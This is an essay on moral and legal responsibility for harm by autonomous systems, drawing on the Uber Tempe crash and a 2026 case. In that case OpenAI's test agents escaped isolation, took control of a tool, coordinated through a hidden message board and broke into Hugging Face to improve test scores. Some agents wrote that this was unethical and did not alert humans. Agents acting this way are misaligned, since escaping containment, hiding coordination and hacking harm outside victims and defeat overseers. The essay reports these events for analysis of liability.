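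Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no such activity. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said she had been reading messages on a work phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

The safety driver had completed the same route in autonomous mode 73 times. People who supervise a machine that seldom fails tend to stop paying attention, and the more reliable the machine, the worse they become at noticing its failures. This is called automation complacency. It is a fair excuse for a driver whose mind wanders on her 74th trip, but a much weaker one for a driver who starts a television show knowing that the company's rules forbid it.

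Uber, however, had good reason to expect that some drivers would do this. Its managers seldom watched the recordings from the driver-facing cameras, but in less than a year they had caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. They retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried a second employee, who took notes and could also watch the road. Uber then gave both jobs to one person to put more cars on the road.

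The division that ran the tests had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no full-time safety manager and no formal safety plan. It used motorised dummies to train its drivers to watch for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, but it had not designed its software to account for such pedestrians.

At least one employee, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing group, warned senior executives five days before the crash that the software was dangerous, according to Efrati's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. He also said that some drivers had been poorly trained and that others kept their jobs despite repeated mistakes. According to Fortune (2018), he emailed the head of the division, other executives and lawyers, complaining that cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". The NTSB's figures only partly support that complaint, since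 Uber's cars were the ones that hit something in just two of the 37 incidents. But those figures cover only cars that were driving themselves, and Miller may have had others in mind.

Five days is not long to investigate such a complaint, but Uber could have suspended testing while it investigated, as it did in every city the day after Herzberg died. Executives who read Miller's email, thought it might be right and let the tests continue were arguably reckless. The earlier failure to check on the drivers looks more like negligence, although it came close to recklessness once managers knew how many drivers were using their phones.

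Herzberg also contributed to the crash. She crossed in the dark, away from a crosswalk, with enough methamphetamine in her blood to impair her judgment. But people often cross where they should not, and brickwork on the median looked like a path, despite signs directing pedestrians to the crosswalk. Bruce Landsberg, the safety board's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He thought only its exact time and place were unpredictable.

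### One conviction

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked the prosecutor of a neighbouring county, Sheila Polk, to decide whether to charge the company. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but did not explain why. She sent the case back for further review. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019) and ended its testing in Arizona.

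Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because a crash became inevitable once the company decided to send her out alone. The prosecutor replied that her only job was to watch the road.

People in Vasquez's position often become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines several well-known accidents with automated systems and how journalists covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone, Elish argues, protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. People blame the pilot or driver who was there at the end, even if others designed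 the system in a way that left that person little control. MIT Technology Review connects the idea to the Tempe crash and to the case of an investor who lost money to an automated trading system and blamed the man who had sold it to him.

Vasquez only partly fits this description, because Elish's idea applies best to operators who could have done little, and Vasquez could probably have prevented the death by looking up. Her conviction does not seem unjust. But only she was prosecuted, although other people had decided that she would work alone, that nobody would regularly check on her and that the software would wait a second before braking. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. By law the NTSB does not assign blame, but readers can easily mistake such a list for a ranking of guilt.

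### The responsibility gap, step by step

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that people who build a learning machine gradually lose control over it, because its behaviour comes to depend on what it has learned rather than on written instructions. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose such a weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could make mistakes, and Sparrow thought that blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The officer who sent the weapon did not choose the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer.

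Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, summarise the assumptions behind the debate. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and enough knowledge of what it would do.
2. Some machines are so autonomous that neither their designers nor their users have this control or knowledge.
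3. So neither the designers nor the users are responsible for what those machines do.
4. The machines cannot be responsible either.
5. So when such a machine does serious harm, nobody is responsible.

The first step is plausible, but it does not specify how much knowledge is enough. Everyone at Uber knew that the software sometimes misidentified things, since the one-second delay and the human driver were both precautions against such errors, though nobody could have predicted that it would change Herzberg's label so many times in four seconds. They did not need to foresee the details, any more than the keeper who left the tiger's cage open did. It was enough to foresee that the car might fail to recognise someone and hit them.

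The second step fails for most of what went wrong in Tempe. Engineers wrote the rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, chose the one-second delay and the limit on braking, and decided to turn off Volvo's emergency braking. The mislabelling fits Matthias's argument better, because systems like this usually learn to recognise objects from large numbers of examples, and nobody decided that a woman with a bicycle should count as a vehicle. But the mislabelling was only one of the causes, and it would have been less likely to lead to a death if the system had kept track of moving objects whatever their labels.

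The third step fails as a result. Vasquez could have braked, and the executives could have kept the second employee or waited for better software. Whether or not the car was responsible, the death left plenty of humans to blame, though most of them faced no legal penalty.

A defender of a responsibility gap can fairly object that Uber was a careless company with a crude system, and that a careful company with a better system would make a harder case. Suppose a car has learned to drive entirely from examples, with no hand-written rules. Its makers have tested it for years and shown that it kills far fewer people than human drivers do. An alert driver is behind the wheel, and every safety system is on. The car swerves into a pedestrian too quickly for the driver to react, and no investigator can find out why.

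Quite possibly nobody is to blame for this death. The same is true when a carefully maintained tyre bursts and the car kills someone, and few people think such deaths raise a philosophical problem. Sparrow would answer that a machine that selects its own victims is not like a tyre. He thought a war could be just only if somebody was responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Even if he is right about war, it does not follow that every harm from a learning machine must be somebody's fault.

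### Releasing a machine that nobody can predict

Several critics reply to Matthias that people can be to blame for what a machine does without controlling it, if they control whether it gets the chance to do it. A man who drives home drunk may be unable to keep the car on the road, but he could have refused the drink or called a taxi. Similarly, a company that cannot predict what its system will do can still decide not to release it. Matthias described a choice between giving up learning machines and accepting the responsibility gap, though he did not think giving them up was realistic. If a company can choose not to release a system, its later lack of control is not a complete excuse.

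This reply does not show that whoever releases an unpredictable machine is at fault, because the release is blameworthy only if the risk was unjustified. The maker of the safer car in the example knew that it would eventually kill somebody, but was still right to sell it because other cars would have killed more. Under this reply, blame depends on what the makers knew and hoped to gain before they lost control. The same is true of releasing a chemical or a virus.

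In practice, though, companies seldom make one decision to release a system. At Uber, some people chose the braking limit and others reduced the number of employees in each car, and perhaps neither decision alone would have caused Herzberg's death. This is the problem of many hands, and it can arise without a learning machine.

### Kiener's abundance of responsibility

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the trouble with harm done by AI is that too many people are responsible for it. He uses "responsible" to mean morally answerable rather than blameworthy, so that others can ask a person to explain and justify what he did. In his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they fulfilled that duty.

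Kiener's main example is Williams's blameless lorry driver. Most people would be appalled if he told the dead child's parents that it was bad luck and nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the parents have a right to an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and failed. He bases this on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when somebody fails to do what it requires. A father who promised to take his children to the beach today but cannot should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Likewise, a driver who has failed to protect a child owes the parents the next best thing, which includes an honest answer.

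Many people were answerable for the Tempe crash in this sense, including the engineers who designed the software, the managers who decided how to supervise the drivers, and Vasquez. Herzberg's family could demand an explanation from each of them without first proving that anybody was careless. This makes the view attractive, because the people who have lost someone usually know the least about how the machine worked.

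Other philosophers reject Kiener's account. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for things that reflect their judgment, and the lorry driver's judgment was not at fault. Kiener admits that his argument is not conclusive and presents it as the best explanation of what we expect of the driver. But even if he is right, he has not filled the gap that worried Matthias and Sparrow. Unlike strict liability, answerability allows people to avoid blame by showing that they took proper care. An engineer could give a complete and honest answer and turn out to have done nothing wrong, in which case we would still not know whom to blame.

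### Whether the machine could be to blame

The fourth step of the argument assumes that machines cannot be responsible. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte disagree. The kind of blame they discuss is judging somebody badly because of what their action shows about them, and disapproving of it. It need not involve anger or the belief that anybody deserves punishment. If Abegail steps on your foot because somebody pushed her, it shows nothing about her, but if Babila does it because she wants to hurt you, it shows that she is cruel. Philosophers say that Babila's action expresses a bad quality of will.

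They then imagine Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Nobody is watching and stopping would take time, so he runs the man over. Travis shows a complete lack of concern for the man, though he does not hate him. Altehenger and her colleagues argue that the behaviour of some AI systems, including ones that already exist or soon will, can also express a lack of good will. They base this on a theory that explains the quality of a person's will by what the person desires, and they think an AI system can have desires in the relevant sense.

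One objection is that such a system does not want anything and merely behaves as if it did. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) rely only on a minimal kind of agency, in which a system has something like beliefs and goals and acts on them. They accept that this may not be enough to make a system blameworthy, since toddlers and many animals also have it. But they argue that blaming AI systems can still make sense if it does some of the useful things that blame does among humans. They doubt that blame could give a machine what it deserves, because it probably cannot hurt a machine. Blame could still express a protest, show that the speaker cares about the rule the machine broke, or start a discussion about what went wrong.

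Even on this view, it is hard to blame the car that killed Herzberg. Its software had no record that a person was there, so it cannot have decided that she mattered less than arriving on time. If we compare it with a human, it was more like a driver with very poor eyesight than like Travis, and we would want to know who had allowed that driver on the road.

An unaligned superintelligence would be much more like Travis. It would presumably understand what people are and that its plan would kill them, and it would carry out the plan anyway. If any machine could deserve blame, this one could. So the fourth step of the argument, which seems true of the Uber car, becomes less certain as machines improve.

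Even if the machine is to blame, its makers are not necessarily less so. Someone else's choice can reduce one's own blame. Parents who brought up their son decently are not usually to blame if he robs a bank at 35, because he has been making his own decisions for years and they had no special reason to expect a robbery. But the makers of an AI system choose its training, can test it thousands of times, and decide whether to release it. If the machine had a bad will, we would have to ask how it got there, and if its makers could have found the fault but did not look, the machine's guilt would be evidence that they were at fault too.

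Blaming one person also does not leave less blame for others. If two men push a third off a bridge, the other's help does not halve either man's guilt. Similarly, Vasquez's guilt does not reduce that of the managers who ignored drivers' phone use. Compensation does have to be divided, because the family should receive a certain sum only once, and this may be why people so easily think of blame as something to divide too.

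### Experiments on blaming machines

Psychologists have found that people sometimes shift blame from humans to machines. In an experiment published in 2021, Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart asked 347 people to read about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser, and varied the system's abilities between participants. Those who thought the system knew about the risk were more willing to blame it, and the results suggested that the more sophisticated the system was, the more blame shifted to it from the human who used it.

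In a second experiment the same year, Stuart and Kneer gave 513 participants a story in which a human, a company or a robot knowingly risked serious harm. Participants blamed all three to a similar degree. They also said that the robot really knew of the risk, even though they could have answered that it "knew" only in a manner of speaking. They blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it did not, the opposite of how people usually judge humans. Stuart and Kneer suggest that participants may have sensed that blaming the robot for real harm would let the humans escape blame.

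Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha ran two experiments on bail decisions in 2021, with 200 participants each. Participants blamed an AI system about as much as a human who did the same job, but they gave the human more responsibility for what should happen in future. In three further studies, published in 2023 with 1,153 participants in total, the same researchers also asked about designers and users. Participants blamed the designers and users more when they considered the outcome more harmful or unfair. This made little or no difference to how much they blamed the machine, which depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all.

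In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported experiments on a situation much closer to the Tempe crash, in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. But if both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. Elish's theory would predict this pattern, which may help explain why so much attention fell on Vasquez.

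Carro and Lagnado's bank-theft experiments are more encouraging for anyone who wants the developer's role to still be considered, because participants who heard about the developer did not see the AI as less of a cause.

All these participants were reacting to short written stories, and their answers show how people assign blame, not how they should. But the results give companies a reason to describe their products as independent minds. If Kneer and Stuart are right, a customer or juror who believes that description will blame the machine more and the people behind it less. Courts and journalists should therefore be suspicious when a company that has advertised its control over a product claims, after an accident, that the product acted on its own.

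### Whether the gap grows as machines improve

More capable systems make some parts of the problem worse. Investigators could reconstruct Herzberg's death because Uber's software used labels and rules that a person could read. If a system learns everything from examples, there may be no rule to find, and it will be harder to prove which decision led to the harm. Human supervisors will also be less useful. A driver who has watched a car work well for ten years will be even less attentive than Vasquez was after 73 trips, and someone supervising a superintelligence may not understand what it is doing even if he watches constantly. Companies could still employ such a supervisor and blame him for the harm.

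These difficulties make it hard to find out who is to blame and to blame the right person, but they do not show that nobody is to blame. The responsibility gap probably shrinks as machines improve, at least for dangerous ones, because the machine becomes a more plausible target of blame and its makers have had more warnings from earlier systems and their own tests. The gap may remain for a machine whose makers had good evidence that it was safe and then had extraordinarily bad luck.

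The makers of a superintelligence are unlikely to have such evidence if they cannot predict what it will do. Matthias treated unpredictability as a reason to excuse the people who build learning machines, and it can excuse those who had no idea that their machine was unpredictable. But a company that knows this before it switches the machine on knows something important about the risk, so it cannot use its ignorance of the details as an excuse. Similarly, a driver who sets off in thick fog cannot excuse himself afterwards by saying that he could not see the road.

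## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents: how blame and liability were assigned

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction. The damage was modest, but the attack resembled, on a small scale, the accident people fear from a superintelligence. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack another company, and OpenAI found out too late to stop them. A court has to decide whether somebody pays for such harm, even if philosophers have not resolved the responsibility gap.

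### What OpenAI could have noticed before the attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that the company used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, and weakened the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. He wrote the article in the week that OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in.

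Developers have good reason to test models with weakened safeguards. Criminals may find a way round the safeguards, and testing only the guarded version would not show what they could then do with the model. But safety during such tests depends almost entirely on isolating the agents and monitoring them. OpenAI meant to cut them off from the internet, apart from one internal software tool.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that later sued OpenAI, claims that this isolation had failed well before July. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports the following dates from LASST's complaint.

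| Date in 2026 | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents use the internal tool to reach the internet |
| 26 June | Agents take administrator control of the tool |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the tool offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests, and agents soon set up a new hidden message board |
| 10 and 11 July | Agents use leaked passwords and other means to get into Hugging Face's systems |

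These are allegations, though LASST took much of its account from two reports published on 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. If the dates are right, the agents had internet access for almost six weeks before OpenAI took the tool offline, and OpenAI started again two days later.

OpenAI's blame depends most on how much it understood on 7 July. LASST says that OpenAI knew its agents were "running amok", according to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claims only that the company ignored or missed the signs, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. LASST's version suggests recklessness, while missing the signs would be negligence at most.

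The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and announced that an autonomous AI system was behind them, but it did not know whose system it was. On 21 July, OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own.

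About 1,200 agents had communicated through the hidden channel, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to LASST's complaint, they were seeking data to improve their test scores. METR found that some agents' written reasoning described their actions as "out of scope and unethical", and that the agents did not try to alert a human. These agents are somewhat more plausible targets of blame than the software in the Uber car because they described their own misconduct, although a model can write such a description without understanding it as a person would.

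For judging OpenAI, it matters more that the agents wrote these sentences at all. No one could have read everything that 1,200 agents wrote, but software could have searched it for signs of hacking and alerted somebody. An agent that describes its plan as hacking, as one of these did, is much easier to catch than one that hides its intentions. OpenAI therefore can't excuse its ignorance by saying that AI models are hard to understand, at least for the agents that wrote down what they were doing.

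### OpenAI's apologies and denials

OpenAI has never denied that its agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. It called the attack a serious incident, published its technical report, and later paused some of its training. Sam Altman described the attack as the most severe incident the company had found. But OpenAI called LASST's suit "completely without merit", and when California also sued, a spokesperson said the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

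OpenAI has accepted that it caused the harm and has a duty to prevent it from happening again, but it denies that it broke the law. These positions are consistent. It has said much less about whether anyone there deserves blame, which is unsurprising, because its opponents could use such an admission in court.

OpenAI's agents also got into other organisations' systems, including an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Bot Mutiny, that happened in June, and Australia found out from an email. OpenAI apologised to Australia, which is a good example of what Kiener means by being answerable. A company would not normally apologise for something that had nothing to do with it, so by apologising, OpenAI accepted that it had to explain the agent's act. It did not admit that anyone was careless. The Australians may still want to know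 why the agent got in and why nobody stopped it, and an apology means much less without those answers.

California's attorney general was less satisfied with OpenAI's answers. He subpoenaed the company and says it sent back mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff. On 31 July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it would not take legal action at that time, though he wanted some way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. He had earlier said that the incident showed the need to work on AI safety openly and collaboratively, which a lawsuit would not have helped.

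Tyler Whitmer, who founded LASST, decided that somebody should sue OpenAI after Hugging Face declined to and the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). He thought there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so it presumably has little to gain from suing one.

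A victim's decision not to sue is weak evidence about who was to blame. A woman whose neighbour burns down her shed may let the matter drop because she likes him or because he is also her landlord, but neither reason changes how careless he was with the bonfire. Private lawsuits enforce the law only when the victim has something to gain from suing. Companies that depend on one another may often prefer to settle quietly, even when the danger extends to people outside the industry.

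### The suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

LASST filed its suit in San Francisco on 29 September against OpenAI's operating company and the foundation that controls it. LASST accuses both of breaking California's computer-crime law, which forbids accessing another's computer system, or causing it to be accessed, "knowingly and without permission". It also says they took data without permission and introduced harmful code.

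LASST was not hacked, so it is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a plaintiff to challenge another's unlawful business practices if they caused the plaintiff a loss. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and others about the attack. Although LASST gave the briefings voluntarily, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Allowing such suits also means a case can go ahead when the hacked company chooses not to sue.

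LASST is asking for an injunction rather than damages. The court order would forbid OpenAI to knowingly access other people's computers without permission, whether directly or through its agents. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that Whitmer hopes the injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI. LASST is thus trying to enforce a forward-looking responsibility. But the word "knowingly" could weaken the order. If OpenAI again failed to notice what its agents were doing, it could say that it had not knowingly accessed anything, and LASST would have to win the same argument again.

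The lawsuit against OpenAI appears to be the first public case to try to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems, according to a report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

### California's suit

On 16 November Bonta filed his own suit in the same court. He said the attack was "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth before safety, even though stories about it evoked science fiction about rogue machines. He was rejecting the idea that the machines' actions had broken the causal link between the company and the harm.

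The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about the safety of its testing and of creating a public nuisance. A public nuisance harms or endangers a whole community, as a factory does when it fills a town with smoke. The nuisance claim resembles the argument about risk in the flu case, because the state cites both the harm already done and the danger that unsafe testing creates for businesses, public institutions and internet users. It argues that this danger outweighs the social value of such tests.

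OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They still bear on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, but how much depends on when they happened and when OpenAI discovered them. If it discovered most of them only in the review after the attack, they show that its monitoring was poor, not that it had 80 warnings.

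California wants the court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 episodes counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for a company of OpenAI's size. The fine could be far higher if the court counted every person whom OpenAI misled as a separate violation. By mid-November no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

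### Why OpenAI does not answer for an agent as it would for an employee

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had chosen, trained and supervised him well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Employers profit from their employees' work and decide how to organise it, so it seems fair that employers also pay for harm their employees do in the course of that work.

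The rule does not clearly apply to an AI agent, because it makes an employer pay for a legal wrong that somebody else committed. A machine is not a legal person and owes nobody a legal duty, so the agents committed no legal wrong for OpenAI to answer for. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. The current legal position is hard to defend, because it lets a company reduce its liability by giving a dangerous job to a machine.

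Legislators could change this by treating an agent as if it had an employee's duties. Weil thinks OpenAI would then probably be liable, because the agents used forbidden means to pursue the goal it had set them, a high score. He compares them to a nightclub bouncer who breaks a customer's arm while throwing him out. The nightclub is liable for that injury, but it would not be if the bouncer left his post to beat up a romantic rival.

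Developers should be liable if their AI wipes out a city in pursuit of goals they never intended, which is the case people fear most. Under the distinction above, the employer's rule would probably excuse them, because the AI would resemble the bouncer who left his post. But the nightclub did not give the bouncer his jealousy, whereas an AI gets its goals from the training its developers chose, even when the goals are not the ones they wanted. Their failure to control those goals is a reason to hold them liable.

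### Intention and knowledge in computer-crime law

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission. OpenAI intended to run a test, and nobody suggests that it wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. Its lawyers could therefore argue that no one had the required intent, unless a court was willing to attribute intent to the agents themselves.

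No court has yet decided how to judge intention when an AI system breaks in by itself, according to law firms cited by The Indian Express. The closest ruling, on 5 August, concerned AI agents acting for human users. An American appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed with a claim against Perplexity, whose agents had covertly accessed private Amazon accounts.

California's computer-crime law requires knowledge, which may be easier to prove. LASST claims that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in with actual knowledge or "willful blindness", which means deliberately avoiding the truth. The lead companies arguably did this when they dropped Henderson's inquiry. But if OpenAI's staff believed on 7 July that they had fixed the problem, they were mistaken about their own security rather than wilfully blind. Knowing that agents had reached the internet is also not quite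 the same as knowing that they would attack someone.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He says the company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as going ahead despite being substantially certain that the crime would happen. Recklessness in the ordinary moral sense does not require near certainty, so OpenAI could be morally reckless and still fall far short of the standard for a criminal conviction.

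### What a negligence claim would have to prove

Most victims of a runaway agent would probably sue for negligence. They would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that this failure caused their loss.

Weil thought this could be difficult for Hugging Face. Its best argument seemed to be that OpenAI should not have weakened the safeguards, but the tests had real benefits, and OpenAI had taken other precautions by instructing its models not to behave this way, training them to obey and isolating them. A court would first have to decide what counts as reasonable care when even developers cannot verify whether a model is aligned. OpenAI also held most of the evidence.

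Weil wrote a month before the reports of 26 August, and the dates in LASST's complaint make the case look stronger. Even if weakening the safeguards was reasonable, Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI was careless to restart the tests on 7 July, after agents had taken control of the one tool connecting them to the outside world. OpenAI would need to show what it checked during those two days and why it thought the repair was good enough.

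OpenAI could also argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in because no agent had ever done anything like it. Calo thinks OpenAI might be able to use this argument but later developers will not, since proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three companies' systems since April, and Meta has reported a similar incident. Bonta points out that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Most of those warnings were not about its own test agents, but they make it hard for OpenAI to claim that it had never considered the possibility.

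OpenAI's remark that every major lab faces the same challenge would help the company only a little in court. A court may treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not provide radios. The danger is also more foreseeable if every lab loses control of its agents.

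### What AB 316 rules out

AB 316, a Californian law in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from using the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST relies on the law to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents.

The law bars OpenAI from arguing that it is not liable because the agents acted by themselves, but it leaves other defenses open. A plaintiff must still prove a legal wrong, such as negligence or knowingly causing a break-in. A developer may still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury, or that others share responsibility. Meta blamed its own incident on a mistake by Irregular, the outside firm that was testing its model. OpenAI may also argue that it could not reasonably have foreseen that the agents would break in by themselves. In a negligence case, that argument could give it much of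 the same protection as the barred defense.

Still, under AB 316, a machine's independence is not a defence in itself. The court has to look at what people did before the machine acted, which was also the basis for blame in the Uber case.

### Weil's comparison with keepers of wild animals

Weil would avoid most of these arguments about fault. American courts already impose strict liability for activities that remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care, such as blasting with explosives, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. If a tiger escapes and hurts someone, its keeper must pay even if he locked the cage and checked it twice.

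Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI belongs in this category, and that the Hugging Face attack shows why, since OpenAI's precautions did not look obviously careless but still failed. Strict liability would spare victims having to prove what went wrong inside a company they cannot inspect. It would also encourage the developer, who knows the system best, to look for the cheapest ways to make it safer, including precautions that no court would have thought to require.

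Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, notes that others would rather have courts ask whether the developer was negligent or whether the accident was unavoidable. But somebody has to bear the loss, and the company is a better candidate than the victim, even if it did everything right, because it created the danger for its own purposes and the victim had no say in it. Holding such a careful company liable can still seem unfair.

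A more serious objection to strict liability is that developers receive only part of the benefit of their work. If an AI system helps thousands of hospitals but its maker receives a small share of the value, having to pay for every accident might make the maker abandon a system that does far more good than harm. This is a good reason not to apply strict liability to everything an AI does, but it is a much weaker reason to exempt attacks on strangers' computers, because an AI system can help hospitals without carrying out such attacks.

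Strict liability might also discourage honesty. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI identified itself. A company that expected to pay damages however careful it had been might be tempted to say nothing, or to run fewer tests of dangerous abilities. Running fewer tests would leave the company worse off if the danger then appeared in a product with millions of users, but saying nothing could save it money. Strict liability would therefore work better alongside a legal duty to report such incidents, with penalties large enough to outweigh what a company might save by hiding one.

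Opponents can also question the comparison with tigers. Everyone agrees that tigers are dangerous, but most AI systems harm nobody in this way, and it is hard to separate the dangerous systems from the harmless ones. Under the common law, a dog's owner is strictly liable for a bite if he already knew that the dog was dangerous. A court that refused to treat every advanced AI like a tiger could still apply the same rule to a developer who knew that its agent had escaped from a test. That rule might have covered OpenAI after 5 July, depending on what the company knew.

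Bills in Rhode Island and New York take an approach close to Weil's. The developer would have to pay, however careful it was, if its AI did something that would be a legal wrong if a human did it. This would apply only when neither the user nor anyone who modified the system intended the act or was negligent.

### The European Union's product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly defines software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers must pay for harm caused by a defect whether or not they were careless. If the technology is so complex that a victim would have excessive difficulty proving the defect, a court can presume the defect once the victim has shown that it is likely.

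These rules would have done little for Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim under them, and they do not cover damage to data used professionally. An unreleased model in a laboratory has probably not reached the market. In most cases, a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. The defence would have protected the makers of CFCs before 1974. Developers who say that nobody knows how to check whether an AI is aligned might try to use it, but knowing that a product cannot be checked is very different from having no reason to suspect it.

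### Harms too large to pay for

Hugging Face lost control of some internal data and passwords and had to clean up its systems. OpenAI could easily pay for that. If the agents had attacked a power grid or a hospital network instead, the damages might have exceeded OpenAI's entire value. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when it doesn't have the money to pay what a court orders.

This badly weakens the deterrent. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion plans a test with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of harm.

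Expected harm to others = 0.001 × $100 trillion = $100 billion

Expected cost to the company = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

Even under perfect strict liability, the company would face only a hundredth of the expected cost, so it would run the test if it hoped to gain $2 billion, even though that would be a terrible deal for everyone else.

Weil suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would want to inspect a developer's precautions before covering it, and might charge a careless developer more. He thinks the duty to insure should begin when a company uses a model internally, or even earlier, because the Hugging Face attack came from a test, not a product on sale. But some risks are too large for any insurer to cover, or would affect all its customers at once.

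For those risks, Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts add to compensation in order to punish and deter. After a smaller accident, the court would make the company pay for the uninsurable risk it had taken as well as the harm it had done. In the example, the company escapes $99 billion of the expected cost. If the test also had an even chance of causing a small accident, the court could make up the difference by adding about $200 billion to the damages for that accident. But if the chance of a small accident was only 1 in 20, the court would have to add about $2 trillion, twice what the company is worth. Weil's proposal therefore works only if plenty of small accidents usually happen before a disaster.

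The proposal would also face a legal obstacle. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and damages scaled to a possible catastrophe could be thousands of times larger than Hugging Face's clean-up bill. The proposal still makes moral sense, because companies would pay something even for risks that happen to turn out well, like the one the luckier laboratory director took. But a court would have to quantify the risk, and there is no agreed way to do that for AI.

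No sum could compensate for human extinction, and nobody would be left to receive it. The threat of a lawsuit also wouldn't make developers any more careful than the prospect of their own deaths already does, because they wouldn't survive to be sued.

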